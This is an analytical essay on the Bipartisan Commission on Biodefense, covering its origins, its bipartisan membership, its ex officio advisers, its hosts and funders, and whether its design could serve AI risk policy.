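# The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense: its co-chair and ex officio design, and whether AI risk policy could use it

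## What is the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense?

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a group of former senior US officials from both parties who study how well the United States can cope with biological threats. It began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. Private donors fund it, a small professional staff runs it, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on foreign and security policy, has hosted it since 2025. The commission has no legal authority. It holds meetings, writes reports, and tries to persuade Congress and the White House to act on them.

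### Biodefense and the agencies that share it

Biodefense is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to biological attacks, laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015), the first report of the commission, then called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, includes examples of all three. The anthrax used in the 2001 attacks came from a US Army research institute. In 2014, decades-old vials of smallpox virus were found in a government freezer in Bethesda, Maryland, where earlier searches had missed them. Ebola reached the United States the same year. In the first days of an outbreak, nobody may know whether it is deliberate, accidental or natural, but much of the response is the same in each case. Doctors have to recognise the disease, laboratories have to confirm it, and vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests (known as medical countermeasures)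 have to be available.

Biodefense is too broad for one department. The Blueprint opens with a fictional attack on Washington, in which terrorists release a modified Nipah virus that also spreads among livestock. The fictional committee chairman who recounts the disaster blames the departments of health, agriculture, homeland security and defense, along with the FBI, the intelligence agencies and Congress. State and city health departments, hospitals and drug companies also have duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses the term "biodefense enterprise" for the systems at every level of government, and in the private sector, that help protect the country from a catastrophic biological event.

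Responsibility for biodefense also became more scattered over time. From 1943 to 1969, the United States had a biological weapons programme, and the military took the lead on biological threats. When the programme ended, the Department of Defense gave up that role, and no civilian department managed to take it over. In 1977, President Carter assigned the health department to produce a national strategy for pandemic influenza, but there was none until the White House produced one itself in 2005.

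Biodefense posts inside the White House came and went with presidents. In 1998 Donna Shalala, then Secretary of Health and Human Services, lent the National Security Council staff a public health officer, who became the first person there formally assigned to biodefense. The post disappeared after the 2000 election. In 2002 Tom Ridge, then an assistant to President George W. Bush, set up a biodefense directorate in the new Homeland Security Council, which President Obama's staff reorganisation later eliminated. Shalala and Ridge both went on to join the panel, whose members acknowledged in the Blueprint's preface that they had played a part in national biodefense and shared responsibility for its shortcomings.

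Counts of the people and agencies involved differ. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense found as many as a dozen departments and agencies, and more than fifty political appointees who each held some part of the mission and largely acted on their own. *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy*, a 2020 paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts the number of agencies at over 20. GAO had reported more than two dozen presidential appointees with biodefense duties as early as 2011. The totals presumably depend on how broadly biodefense is defined. GAO had also concluded, four years before the panel did, that no person or office was responsible for overseeing the whole effort, so the commission's central complaint has independent support.

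One of the first attempts to fix this problem, a 2018 national strategy, made the Secretary of Health and Human Services chair of a group of agencies. Two years later, GAO found that the group still lacked clear processes, roles and responsibilities for making joint decisions.

### How the panel began

The Blueprint's acknowledgments credit the idea for the Commission to Robert Kadlec, a physician and retired Air Force colonel who had directed biodefense policy at the Homeland Security Council. Kadlec thought that progress had stalled short of what was needed and that a panel of prominent people could restart it. He became the Commission's founding staff director. Congressional aides encouraged the plan from the beginning, and two Washington-area research institutions agreed to host it.

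The commission first met on December 4, 2014, with Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge as co-chairs. Lieberman had represented Connecticut in the Senate, first as a Democrat and later as an independent. Ridge, a Republican, had been governor of Pennsylvania and then the first Secretary of Homeland Security. Four other former officials served with them. The Hudson Institute (2014), one of the two hosts, announced that the panel would assess the nation's preparedness and finish with a single study, due in the spring of 2015. The commission is still at work twelve years later, though nothing in the announcement suggested it would be.

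The panel held three more day-long meetings by April 2015. Each of the four meetings covered one part of the federal government's own scheme for biodefense: awareness of threats, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery. Four outside groups, including New York City's health department and an industry association called the Alliance for Biosecurity, also ran workshops and brought their findings to the panel. The staff then sorted what the speakers had said into a table, compared it with the capabilities that the 2004 presidential directive on biodefense called for, and looked for gaps. The analysis was qualitative. The panel published the Blueprint on October 28, 2015, with 33 recommendations, the first of which was to put the Vice President in charge of biodefense.

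The Commission's members wrote in the preface, "We provided this charge to ourselves," and added that neither Congress nor the President had commissioned the work.

### Commissions with a law behind them, and without

A blue-ribbon commission is a panel of eminent people, usually from outside the sitting government, who study a question and publish nonbinding advice. The term is informal and covers bodies with quite different origins.

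The best-known American examples are statutory commissions. An act of Congress creates each one and gives it a mandate, public money and usually an end date. The law doesn't define these commissions, so the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) uses a working definition with five parts: Congress establishes the body, it is temporary, its role is advisory or commemorative, members of Congress appoint at least some of its commissioners, and it reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress has created 174 commissions since 1989. The one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 had 80 full-time paid employees.

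The biodefense commission meets only the advisory part of this definition. It is a private body organized like a public one, and the word "commission" in its present name may well lead readers of its reports to take it for an official inquiry.

The most obvious power the panel lacks is the subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, which a private body cannot issue. Few statutory commissions can issue one either. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, identified only 12 with subpoena authority since 1989. Congress commonly grants commissions a right to request information from federal agencies, but the statute seldom provides a way to enforce it. The panel had to rely on invitations, which worked rather well. Two sitting senators, Republican Richard Burr and Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, spoke at its meetings, as did serving officials from the National Security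 Council staff, the FBI and the federal agency that buys medical countermeasures.

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense did not review some programmes, intelligence and budget documents because they were secret or otherwise unavailable, and its report lists this among the study's limits. According to an endnote in the same report, however, both classified and unclassified intelligence informed the discussion of the threat. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the endnote refers to what members, staff and witnesses already knew from their government jobs. If so, the panel drew on knowledge that a group of academics would not have had, though outsiders could not check it.

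The panel also lacked public funding. Congress has spent from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million on a single commission, and it often lets commissions borrow federal employees and office space. The panel had to raise its own money from universities, foundations and industry. It ran short and cited lack of funds as a reason for making no site visits.

The Commission also had no one who was required to respond to its reports. Most statutory commissions have little advantage in this respect. The statute names the report's recipients, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress usually has no obligation to act on a commission's work or even respond to it. The familiar exception is the series of commissions on closing military bases, whose lists Congress considered under special fast-track rules.

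How members are chosen is a less visible difference, but it may matter more for a body that calls itself bipartisan. When Congress creates a commission, leaders of both parties typically choose or recommend its members, so each party has some stake in its conclusions. The biodefense panel's members were distinguished Republicans and Democrats, but no party leader picked them, and they represented only themselves. Critics already object that members of statutory commissions answer to no voters, and the objection is stronger against people who appointed themselves.

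In return, the panel gained control over its own work. Its members first planned to cover both chemical and biological threats, but dropped chemical threats when they judged the biological danger more pressing. A commission with a legal mandate would have had to keep to its assignment or ask Congress to change it. The report came out in late October, months after the spring date the Hudson Institute had announced, but the panel had no legal deadline to meet. Straus found that nearly all commission statutes set a deadline for the final report, sometimes less than six months away.

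Perhaps the biodefense panel's most valuable feature was that it had no end date. Congress usually requires its commissions to terminate, often soon after they report, which leaves the commissioners with no office or staff to follow up on their advice. The biodefense panel instead became a standing body that continued after its first report, and its members promised in the Blueprint to keep monitoring what the government did. A standing body can take advice that one Congress ignores to the next, and a proposal that looks excessive in a quiet year may get attention during an epidemic. The drawback is that it must keep finding donors and justifying its existence.

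### From 2014 to 2026

After the Blueprint, the panel continued to hold meetings and publish reports, and it later took its present name, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Lieberman remained co-chair until his death in March 2024. In a tribute on the commission's website, Ridge recalled nearly ten years as co-chair with him. Shalala, a member since the first meeting, succeeded Lieberman as co-chair.

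In 2024 the commission also published a new edition of the Blueprint, its fourteenth report, with 36 recommendations and 185 action items, the specific steps it uses to measure progress. On September 25, 2025, the Atlantic Council announced that the commission would join its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, and said the move would extend the commission's reach to other countries. Raj Panjabi, who had been one of the commission's advisers, became a commissioner in February 2026. The Atlantic Council describes the commission as the only body of its kind made up of former high-level policymakers from both parties. The commission has long described itself this way, and nobody independent appears to have checked the claim.

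The commission set out to write one study but has lasted twelve years, which is unusual for such a panel and makes its design worth examining. The question is whether having co-chairs and members from both parties gave it credibility with Republicans and Democrats that lasts when power changes hands. Bipartisan membership alone doesn't show this, so the evidence has to come from what each party did with the commission's advice and whether people trust advice more when both parties endorse it.

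The other question is whether the design could serve AI risk policy, meaning government policy on severe harms from advanced AI, including misuse, accidents and loss of control. A standing commission of former officials might train experts in that field and get both parties to listen to them. The biodefense commission has addressed AI only as it bears on biological threats, in a brief that treats it as the next technology priority for biodefense.

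By 2014, Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama had all adopted policies to strengthen biodefense, and the panel's members noted in their preface that most of the resulting programmes had won support from both parties in Congress. The comparison is harder because the commission inherited some of the agreement it enjoyed, though it may also have created some.

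## Who sits on it, and what do the titles mean?

The commission has two kinds of members. Commissioners are former elected officials and political appointees, and two of them serve as co-chairs. Ex officio members are advisers, mostly scientists and policy specialists, who are listed separately. In October 2015 there were six commissioners and seven ex officio members. By May 2026 there were ten commissioners and three ex officio members, according to the roster in the commission's report *Promote the Antidote* (2026).

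### Counting the parties

The rosters in the commission's reports don't list party, so the table below uses the party under which each commissioner held elected office or, for those who never did, the president who appointed them.

| Commissioner | Best-known public office | Party or appointing president | October 2015 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Lieberman | Senator from Connecticut | Democrat, later independent | Co-chair | Died in 2024 | |
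| Tom Ridge | Secretary of Homeland Security | Republican | Co-chair | Co-chair | Co-chair |
| Donna Shalala | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Democrat | Member | Co-chair | Co-chair |
| Tom Daschle | Senate majority leader | Democrat | Member | Member | Member |
| Jim Greenwood | Representative from Pennsylvania | Republican | Member | Member | Member |
| Ken Wainstein | White House homeland security adviser | George W. Bush, later Biden | Member | Member | Member |
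| Susan Brooks | Representative from Indiana | Republican | | Member | Member |
| Margaret Hamburg | Commissioner of Food and Drugs | Obama | | Member | Member |
| Fred Upton | Chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee | Republican | | Member | Member |
| Anna Eshoo | Representative from California | Democrat | | Member | Member |
| Raj Panjabi | White House senior director for biodefense | Biden | | | Member |

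If Lieberman counts as a Democrat and Wainstein as a Republican, each party had three commissioners in 2015. Republicans led five to four in September 2025, and Panjabi's appointment the following February made it five each. Lieberman and Wainstein are both hard to classify, though, and the totals depend on which party each is assigned to.

Connecticut Democrats rejected Lieberman in their 2006 primary, largely over his support for the Iraq war. He kept his seat by running as an independent and continued to sit with the Democrats in the Senate, but he backed John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, in 2008. He could nominally serve as the Democratic co-chair, but many Democrats would not have regarded him as their representative.

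Wainstein never ran for office as a Republican or a Democrat. When he rejoined in March 2025, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) described his career at length without mentioning a party. He had spent more than 20 years in law enforcement and national security, including as general counsel and chief of staff of the FBI, and was President Bush's homeland security adviser in 2008. Under President Biden, he ran the intelligence office at the Department of Homeland Security from June 2022 to January 2025. Republican is probably the better label, since he rose to prominence under Bush, but it would also be fair to count him with neither party.

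| How the two men count | October 2015 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberman as a Democrat, Wainstein as a Republican | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | 5 Republicans, 4 Democrats | 5 Republicans, 5 Democrats |
| Lieberman as an independent, Wainstein as a Republican | 3 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent | 5 Republicans, 4 Democrats | 5 Republicans, 5 Democrats |
| Lieberman as a Democrat, Wainstein in neither party | 2 Republicans, 3 Democrats, 1 other | 4 Republicans, 4 Democrats, 1 other | 4 Republicans, 5 Democrats, 1 other |
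| Lieberman as a Democrat, Wainstein with his latest president | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | 4 Republicans, 5 Democrats | 4 Republicans, 6 Democrats |

The balance also shifted between these dates. If Wainstein is counted as a Republican, the commission had four Republicans and three Democrats after Lieberman's death, and five Republicans and three Democrats after Wainstein returned a year later. Eshoo's arrival in September 2025 narrowed the gap, and Panjabi's closed it. The commission isn't lopsided by any reasonable count, but it has only occasionally been evenly split.

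### What "ex officio" means here

"Ex officio" is Latin for "from the office". An ex officio member ordinarily sits on a body because of another position they hold. The Chief Justice and the Vice President, for example, are ex officio members of the Smithsonian Institution's board of regents, so a new Vice President takes over the seat from the previous one. The term does not mean that a member cannot vote, though many people assume it does. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual that many American associations follow, generally gives ex officio members the same vote as other members unless an organisation's own rules provide otherwise.

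The term "ex officio" fits only a few of the people who have held that title on the biodefense commission. Of the seven ex officio members in 2015, three had ties to the panel's hosts, the Hudson Institute and the Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies. Lewis Libby, once chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney, was a senior vice president at Hudson. Tevi Troy, a former deputy secretary of health and human services, had been a fellow there. Yonah Alexander directed the Inter-University Center. Libby and Alexander arguably sat on the panel because of their jobs at those institutions.

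No such argument works for the other four, whose positions did not come with a seat on the panel. William Karesh was an executive at EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studies diseases passing between animals and people. Gerald Parker, who had commanded the Army's infectious disease research institute, was a vice president at Texas A&M University's health science center. George Poste directed a research institute at Arizona State University. All three trained as veterinarians, which suited a panel that wanted animal health to have a larger role in biodefense. Rachel Levinson specialized in science policy, and in January 2025 the health department named her chair of its advisory board on biosecurity.

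On this commission, "ex officio" means "adviser", and the later rosters fit the phrase's ordinary meaning even less well. If Libby held his seat as a Hudson executive, it should have lapsed or passed to someone at the Atlantic Council when the commission moved there, but he was still listed in May 2026. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024) lists Panjabi as an ex officio member, although he had already left the White House and no longer held a relevant office.

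The way the commission prints its members' names is more informative than the title. The 2024 Blueprint lists commissioners' former public offices and years of service beneath their names, and puts academic degrees after the names of ex officio members. Panjabi was "Rajesh R. Panjabi, MD" in that report, but two years later, when he was a commissioner, the commission printed his name without the "MD". Hamburg is also a physician, and the commission never printed "MD" after her name. Commissioners are there because they have held power and ex officio members because they know the subject, even when, as with Panjabi, one person is both.

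Seniority in government does not fully explain who gets which title. Troy had been the second-ranking official in a cabinet department, a more senior position than Panjabi's at the White House, yet he was listed as ex officio in 2015 and still was in May 2024. The commission has not published criteria for either title.

### What the advisers do, and who decides

The ex officio advisers have had more influence than their title suggests. In February 2016 a House Armed Services subcommittee invited Wainstein, a member, and Parker, an ex officio member, to present the panel's findings. The hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Outside Views on Biodefense for the Department of Defense* (2016), shows the two men as near equals. They submitted a joint written statement. Wainstein spoke about the threat and the need for a national strategy. Parker covered laboratory safety, detection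 equipment and the protection of troops, and he answered most of the questions on vaccines and stockpiles. Twice a member of the subcommittee asked Wainstein whether he had anything to add, and he declined both times.

Pete Aguilar, a Democratic representative from California, asked how the panel had arrived at its most prominent recommendation, to put the Vice President in charge of biodefense. Parker answered first. He said the panel had considered bringing back a special adviser in the White House, and had heard from three people who had held that job. It had also considered a biodefense "czar". It chose the Vice President because he had the President's ear, could influence budgets, and could deal with state and local governments. Wainstein added, from his own experience in the White House, that department heads do not readily take direction from an equal, and that a National Security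 Council official, however good, would probably not have enough authority.

Some of the panel's expert testimony came from its own advisers, though some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Alexander, Karesh, Parker and Poste all spoke at its meetings in 2014 and 2015. When the subcommittee's chairman later asked what evidence the panel had for its criticism of military preparedness, Wainstein and Parker named Poste, "one of our ex officios", among their sources.

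In an appendix to its 2015 report, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense explained how it used this material. Staff summarised each meeting and prepared a preliminary analysis, which both members and ex officio members reviewed. Members, ex officio members and staff then identified problems and recommended solutions together. The appendix does not include a voting rule or specify who had to approve a recommendation, how the panel settled disagreements, or whether an objection from an ex officio member carried any weight. Lieberman and Ridge signed the preface for everyone, and no other signatures appear.

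In 2026, the commission wrote that staff had drawn on interviews and published research for the toxins report, and had considered the findings in light of the commissioners' own experience. It thanked the ex officio members for their "advice and input", which sounds like a more limited role than the one in 2015. The commission again did not mention votes.

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had five Republicans and five Democrats, the same split as the biodefense commission in 2026, and its members stated in the preface to their report that they were presenting it without dissent. The biodefense commission made no comparable statement in the preface of its 2015 report or in its account of how it prepared the 2026 one, so outsiders have to infer agreement from the names at the front. The members may well agree on everything they publish, since they have known one another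 for years and anyone with a serious objection could resign.

The inference matters most for proposals on which the parties usually differ. In the toxins report, the commission asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hire more food defense inspectors and restore one division to at least its 2024 staffing. It also suggested considering mandatory minimum sentences for illegal possession of toxins. A Republican might hesitate over the staffing and a Democrat over the sentences. If the commission recorded that all ten commissioners had approved both, their party labels would be more informative than they are now.

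The commission doesn't vote, so a majority has no formal use, and whether the parties split five to four or five to five probably has little effect on what it recommends. The party count mainly shows outsiders who is willing to put their name to the work.

### How seats change hands

The existing commission appears to choose its own new members, and it has published no procedure for doing so. Four weeks after Lieberman's death, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2024) named Shalala co-chair, effective immediately. Ridge was sure that Lieberman would have approved, but the announcement contained no information about who chose her or whether there were other candidates. She was easy to agree on, as a founding member who had run the health department for eight years and served a term in the House. She was also a Democrat, so for the first time the co-chairs clearly came from the two major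 parties.

Members can leave for public office and return. Shalala left for her two years in Congress and came back in February 2021 (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2021). Wainstein came back after nearly three years. This keeps experienced people attached to the commission, but it also means the party balance can depend on which members are in government.

New commissioners have mostly been people who already worked on biodefense and knew the commission. Brooks is the clearest example. In the announcement of her and Hamburg's appointments, published by the homeland security news site HSToday, Lieberman credited Brooks with getting many of the 2015 recommendations into the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Advancing Innovation Act, which passed in 2019. Brooks left Congress in January 2021, and by April 2022 both women were on the roster in the commission's *The Athena Agenda*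 (2022). They joined as a pair, one Republican and one Democrat. Hamburg already knew Shalala, having worked under her at the health department in the 1990s.

Upton joined within a month of leaving the House, where he had served for 36 years. George (2023), the commission's executive director, listed him as a commissioner in her February 1, 2023 testimony to the Energy and Commerce Committee and noted that he had long been one of that committee's leaders. Eshoo joined in September 2025, eight months after retiring as the senior Democrat on the same committee's health subcommittee. She and Brooks, also now a commissioner, were the founding co-chairs of the House's biodefense caucus, created in 2018.

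The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) welcomed Eshoo with a list of the laws she had worked on. She had supported the 2006 act that created the federal agency for developing medical countermeasures. She had worked with Upton on the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law on medical research, and on a new agency for high-risk health research. She had also worked with Brooks to renew the pandemic preparedness law in 2019. Eshoo and Upton were linked to the commission's subject, and to each other, through this kind of work. Lieberman had said that Brooks adopted the commission's recommendations while in office, but the commission did not claim this of Eshoo or Upton.

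This kind of recruitment gives the commission people who understand the legislation and still know the committees that write it. It also means that the newer commissioners had shown they could work across party lines before anyone invited them. So agreement between Upton and Eshoo in 2026 is weaker evidence that their parties agree than agreement between a randomly chosen House Republican and House Democrat would be.

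In February 2026 the Atlantic Council (2026) announced Panjabi's promotion from ex officio member. He is the only person who moved between the two lists on the rosters from 2015, 2024 and 2026. The distinction had already become fairly small in his case. When the commission released its new Blueprint in May 2024, he gave interviews alongside Upton and explained what "we've called for" on cleaning indoor air. He is a physician and a senior partner at Flagship Pioneering, a biotechnology investment firm. Shalala called him one of the "next generation leaders".

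His promotion was also part of a larger change. In 2015 none of the commissioners was a physician, and almost everyone with scientific or medical training was on the ex officio list. By 2026 two of the ten commissioners were physicians, and the ex officio list had shrunk to Karesh, Levinson and Libby. Alexander, Parker, Poste and Troy had left it since May 2024. Either the commission now relies less on standing advisers, or it simply has not replaced the four who left.

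The last two appointments both went to Democrats, when Republicans held more seats. That looks deliberate, although the commission did not describe it that way. The next appointment could be more difficult. Ridge is 81 and Shalala is 85, and Ridge is the only Republican to have been co-chair. His successor would need to be a Republican of similar prominence who wants the job and is acceptable to both sides of a party that has changed a lot since 2014.

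### Which Republicans, and which Democrats?

Donald Trump has led the Republican Party since 2016, and most of the commission's Republicans have opposed him in public. Ridge was one of fifty Republican former national security officials who signed a letter in August 2016 saying they would not vote for Trump. In September 2020 he wrote in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that he would vote for Joe Biden. Greenwood had endorsed Biden that August, along with more than twenty other former Republican members of Congress. Wainstein helped organise a similar endorsement by Republican former national security officials.

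Upton's break with Trump hurt him more, because he was still in office. On January 13, 2021, he was one of ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump over the attack on the Capitol. In 2022 he decided not to seek another term, after redistricting put him in the same district as a Republican colleague whom Trump had endorsed.

Brooks is harder to classify, because her record is that of a moderate who sometimes criticised Trump but mostly stayed with her party. In July 2019, only four House Republicans, including Brooks and Upton, voted to condemn Trump's tweets telling four Democratic congresswomen to "go back" to other countries. That December, she and Upton joined the rest of the House Republicans in voting against his first impeachment. She had left Congress before the second impeachment vote in 2021.

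So at least four of the five Republican commissioners have publicly opposed the party's leader. Their government experience is also less recent than the Democrats'. No commissioner has served in a Republican administration since Bush left office in January 2009, so none has worked in a Trump administration. Upton, the most recent Republican officeholder among them, left the House in January 2023. Among the Democrats, Panjabi worked in the Biden White House, and Eshoo was in Congress until January 2025. Even Wainstein's latest government job was in a Democratic administration.

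The Democrats are closer to their party's mainstream than the Republicans are to theirs. Daschle led the party in the Senate, and one of the 2001 anthrax letters was addressed to his office. Between them, Shalala, Hamburg and Panjabi served the last three Democratic presidents. Lieberman was the exception, but he has been replaced as co-chair. A Democratic White House would therefore recognise the commission's Democratic half as its own people, while the present Republican White House might regard the Republican half as opponents.

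The commission's friendlier contacts with Trump's party have come through people who were never commissioners. Robert Kadlec, its first staff director, became a senior health official in the first Trump administration. In September 2025, when Republicans controlled the House, George was due to testify before a House Homeland Security subcommittee, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Press Releases*. This is odd for a body that puts former officials at the front to vouch for its work. Recruiting another evenly matched pair of commissioners would not change that, but adding a commissioner who had held a senior post under Trump might.

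## Who hosts and funds it, and does that weaken its claim to balance?

A commission with five Republicans and five Democrats could still lean one way if the institutions that host and fund it did. The biodefense commission has no legal status, so other organisations have always hosted it and managed its money. Some of its private donors have sold vaccines and drugs to the government it advises.

### What a host and a fiscal sponsor supply

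A host is the think tank that houses the commission. It supplies meeting rooms, a website, press officers and an existing audience, and the commission takes on some of its reputation. When the Atlantic Council (2025) became the host, it announced that the first public forum would be at its Washington headquarters that December, and it directed press enquiries to its own office. The commission had previously used an outside firm, SRA Communications, for its announcements.

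The money is handled by a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that agrees to accept donations for a project without charitable status. American donors can usually deduct a gift from their taxable income only if it goes to a registered charity, and many foundations prefer to give only to charities. The donor pays the sponsor and names the project. The sponsor sends a receipt, holds the money and pays the project's staff and bills, usually keeping a percentage as a fee. The money legally belongs to the sponsor, which must ensure the project spends it on charitable purposes.

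The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense did its own fundraising, while its sponsor, New Venture Fund, did the bookkeeping. The commission's *Support Us* told donors to make their cheques out to New Venture Fund, with the commission's name on the memo line, and said the fund would provide the tax receipt. Anyone who wanted to leave the commission a bequest was to call its executive director, Asha George.

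A fiscal sponsor has more formal power over a project than a host does, because it could refuse to release the money. But few readers of a report learn who held the donations, so the host probably has more effect on how balanced the commission looks.

### From Hudson to the Atlantic Council

The commission began with two think tanks as hosts, the Hudson Institute and the Inter-University Center for Terrorism Studies, which was part of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. According to Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense*, the commission's largest known donor sent a 2016 grant through the Potomac Institute. By March 2020 Hudson was the fiscal sponsor, and the commission still described it that way in August 2022 (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2022).

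New Venture Fund apparently took over after that, though the date is uncertain. The commission's appeal to donors exists in two undated versions, one naming Hudson as the sponsor and the other naming New Venture Fund. Since the dated announcements all name Hudson, the New Venture Fund version is probably the later one, from some time between August 2022 and the move to the Atlantic Council in September 2025.

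It is unclear who the commission's fiscal sponsor is now. The Atlantic Council did not mention one when it announced the move, and its *about the commission* page describes the commission only as "a privately funded entity". The commission is now an initiative inside one of the Council's centers, and the Council is a registered charity, so the Council could accept grants for the commission directly, without a separate sponsor. That is the most likely arrangement, but New Venture Fund may still hold money that donors gave before the move.

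The Hudson Institute is conservative. As Vice President, Mike Pence chose it for a major speech on China in 2018, and Mike Pompeo became a fellow there after serving as President Trump's Secretary of State. The Potomac Institute works mainly on science and technology for government agencies and has little partisan reputation.

New Venture Fund is much closer to the Democrats. Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm, managed it for most of its history, along with the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a separate group that spends heavily to help Democratic candidates and causes. Republicans in Congress have attacked the whole network as liberal "dark money". As a charity, New Venture Fund may not support candidates, and it handles money for a large number of projects, many of which have nothing to do with elections. The commission may have chosen it because handling money for projects is its main business,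 but a Republican staff member who looked it up would still find plenty of reasons to be suspicious.

The Atlantic Council is a centrist institution strongly committed to NATO and American alliances. It employs former officials from both parties, and it has drawn criticism for accepting money from foreign governments and defence companies. The center that houses the commission is named after Brent Scowcroft, a Republican who was national security adviser to Presidents Ford and George H. W. Bush and endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016. Matthew Kroenig, who runs the center, advised Marco Rubio's 2016 presidential campaign.

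The commission's move from Hudson, a conservative host, to the Atlantic Council, a centrist one, should make it look more balanced, but may have weakened its standing with Republicans. Most of its Republican commissioners had publicly opposed Trump, while people from his administration visited and joined Hudson. Many of the Atlantic Council's Republicans, like Scowcroft, belong to the same wing of the party as the commissioners. Lewis Libby, the Hudson executive who remains an ex officio member, is the commission's main personal link to Hudson.

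The commission's people and advice stayed the same through these changes, which supports its claim to balance. George kept her job and brought her team, the commissioners came too, and the commission still promotes the Blueprint it published in 2024. If Hudson had been using the commission to promote a conservative agenda, its advice would probably have changed when Hudson stopped hosting it.

The new arrangement makes the commission less separate from its host. Kroenig welcomed it as a way for the Scowcroft Center to cover "another threat vector", which suggests he sees the commission as part of the center's own programme. The Council's plan to take the commission's work abroad is reasonable, but the commission's standing in Congress comes from former American officials who know American agencies, and they have no comparable advantage abroad.

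### Where the money comes from

All of the commission's early funding came from the biodefense industry, according to Open Philanthropy's account of an April 2015 grant. By early February 2015, after two meetings, the commission had raised about $125,000, less than half of what it needed. It postponed its third meeting, and staff told Open Philanthropy that they would have to pause without more money.

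Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advised donors, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On its advice, the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave the panel $300,000, a little over half of its total budget of about $570,000. Open Philanthropy guessed that without the grant, the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings and tried to publish a limited version of its report. The panel's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication, so it isn't entirely independent, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the panel's reliance on industry.

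About a third of that first budget, $196,000, went to participants' fees, at roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person for each event. That would pay six members for about four meetings. Another $104,000 went to public relations and $102,500 to salaries. In the budget for the next phase, salaries rose to 49 percent and panel members' fees fell to 17 percent. The panel also planned to hire a government relations firm to build its contacts in Congress. By then it was spending much as an advocacy group would, which fits its decision to continue after its first report.

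The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense later published a list of its donors, without amounts or dates. At that point it had two current donors, Bavarian Nordic and Open Philanthropy. It also listed 18 past donors, including those two, and half of them were companies or their trade association:

- Emergent makes anthrax and smallpox vaccines.
- Bavarian Nordic makes a competing smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox.
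- SIGA makes an antiviral drug for smallpox.
- PharmAthene was developing an anthrax vaccine, and Elusys Therapeutics makes an antitoxin for anthrax.
- Luminex makes diagnostic tests, Boehringer Ingelheim makes human and animal medicines, and REGENXBIO works on gene therapy.
- The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, known as BIO, represents the industry in Washington.

The list also includes Colorado State University, Texas A&M University, the Smith Richardson Foundation, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The rest are mostly small firms and groups concerned with emergency preparedness.

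Some of these donors employed people on the panel. Jim Greenwood, one of the six members in 2015, was president and chief executive of BIO at the time. Gerald Parker, an ex officio member, worked at Texas A&M.

Since 2015, Open Philanthropy has been by far the largest donor whose gifts have known amounts. The table uses its own figures.

| Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | $300,000 | First report |
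| August 2016 | $1,300,000 | Work through the end of 2017 |
| February 2017 | $500,000 | Addition to the 2016 grant |
| January 2018 | $2,588,162 | Two years |
| February 2020 | $2,970,000 | Two grants |
| December 2021 | $1,350,000 | General support |
| July 2022 | $5,200,000 | Two years |
| 2025 | $4,600,000 | Two grants over two years |
| Total | $18,808,162 | |

The grants grew as the panel turned into a standing body. The early ones were for a set stage of work, and Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* (2017) describes the third as a "top-up". In 2018 Open Philanthropy began giving general support for two years at a time. After a smaller award in December 2021, it gave the commission its largest, $5.2 million, again over two years. The most recent award it lists works out at $2.3 million a year, about four times the whole budget for the first report.

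The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and its funder, Open Philanthropy, published different figures for the commission's 2020 funding. The commission's *Commission Receives $2.62 Million Grant to Defend America Against Biological Threats* (2020), published in March, puts the award at $2.62 million. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* lists $2.97 million in two grants and notes that the amount changed in October 2020. The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy added a second grant of $350,000 after the commission's announcement.

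The commission doesn't seem to have added the extra money to its running total. In March 2020, it counted $7.31 million from Open Philanthropy. Its total in *Commission Receives $1.35 Million Grant to Help Take Preemptive Action* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2022) was $8.66 million, exactly $1.35 million more. By Open Philanthropy's figures, the 2022 total should have been about $9.01 million. This looks like careless bookkeeping in a press release, since the commission had no reason to hide a grant that its funder had already made public.

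Open Philanthropy's share of the commission's income is unknown because the list doesn't give the other donors' amounts. The share is evidently large, since Lieberman in 2020 and Ridge in 2022 both called the support "absolutely critical" to the commission's work. Such a donor could close the commission, or at least shrink it drastically, by not renewing a grant.

### What the main funder wants

Open Philanthropy openly acknowledged that its aims differed from the panel's. It wanted to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and was concerned with the whole world, while the panel was trying to protect the United States. It also cared more about germs that could cause a pandemic than about anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. In 2015 it thought it was possible, but unlikely, that it would actively oppose some of the panel's recommendations.

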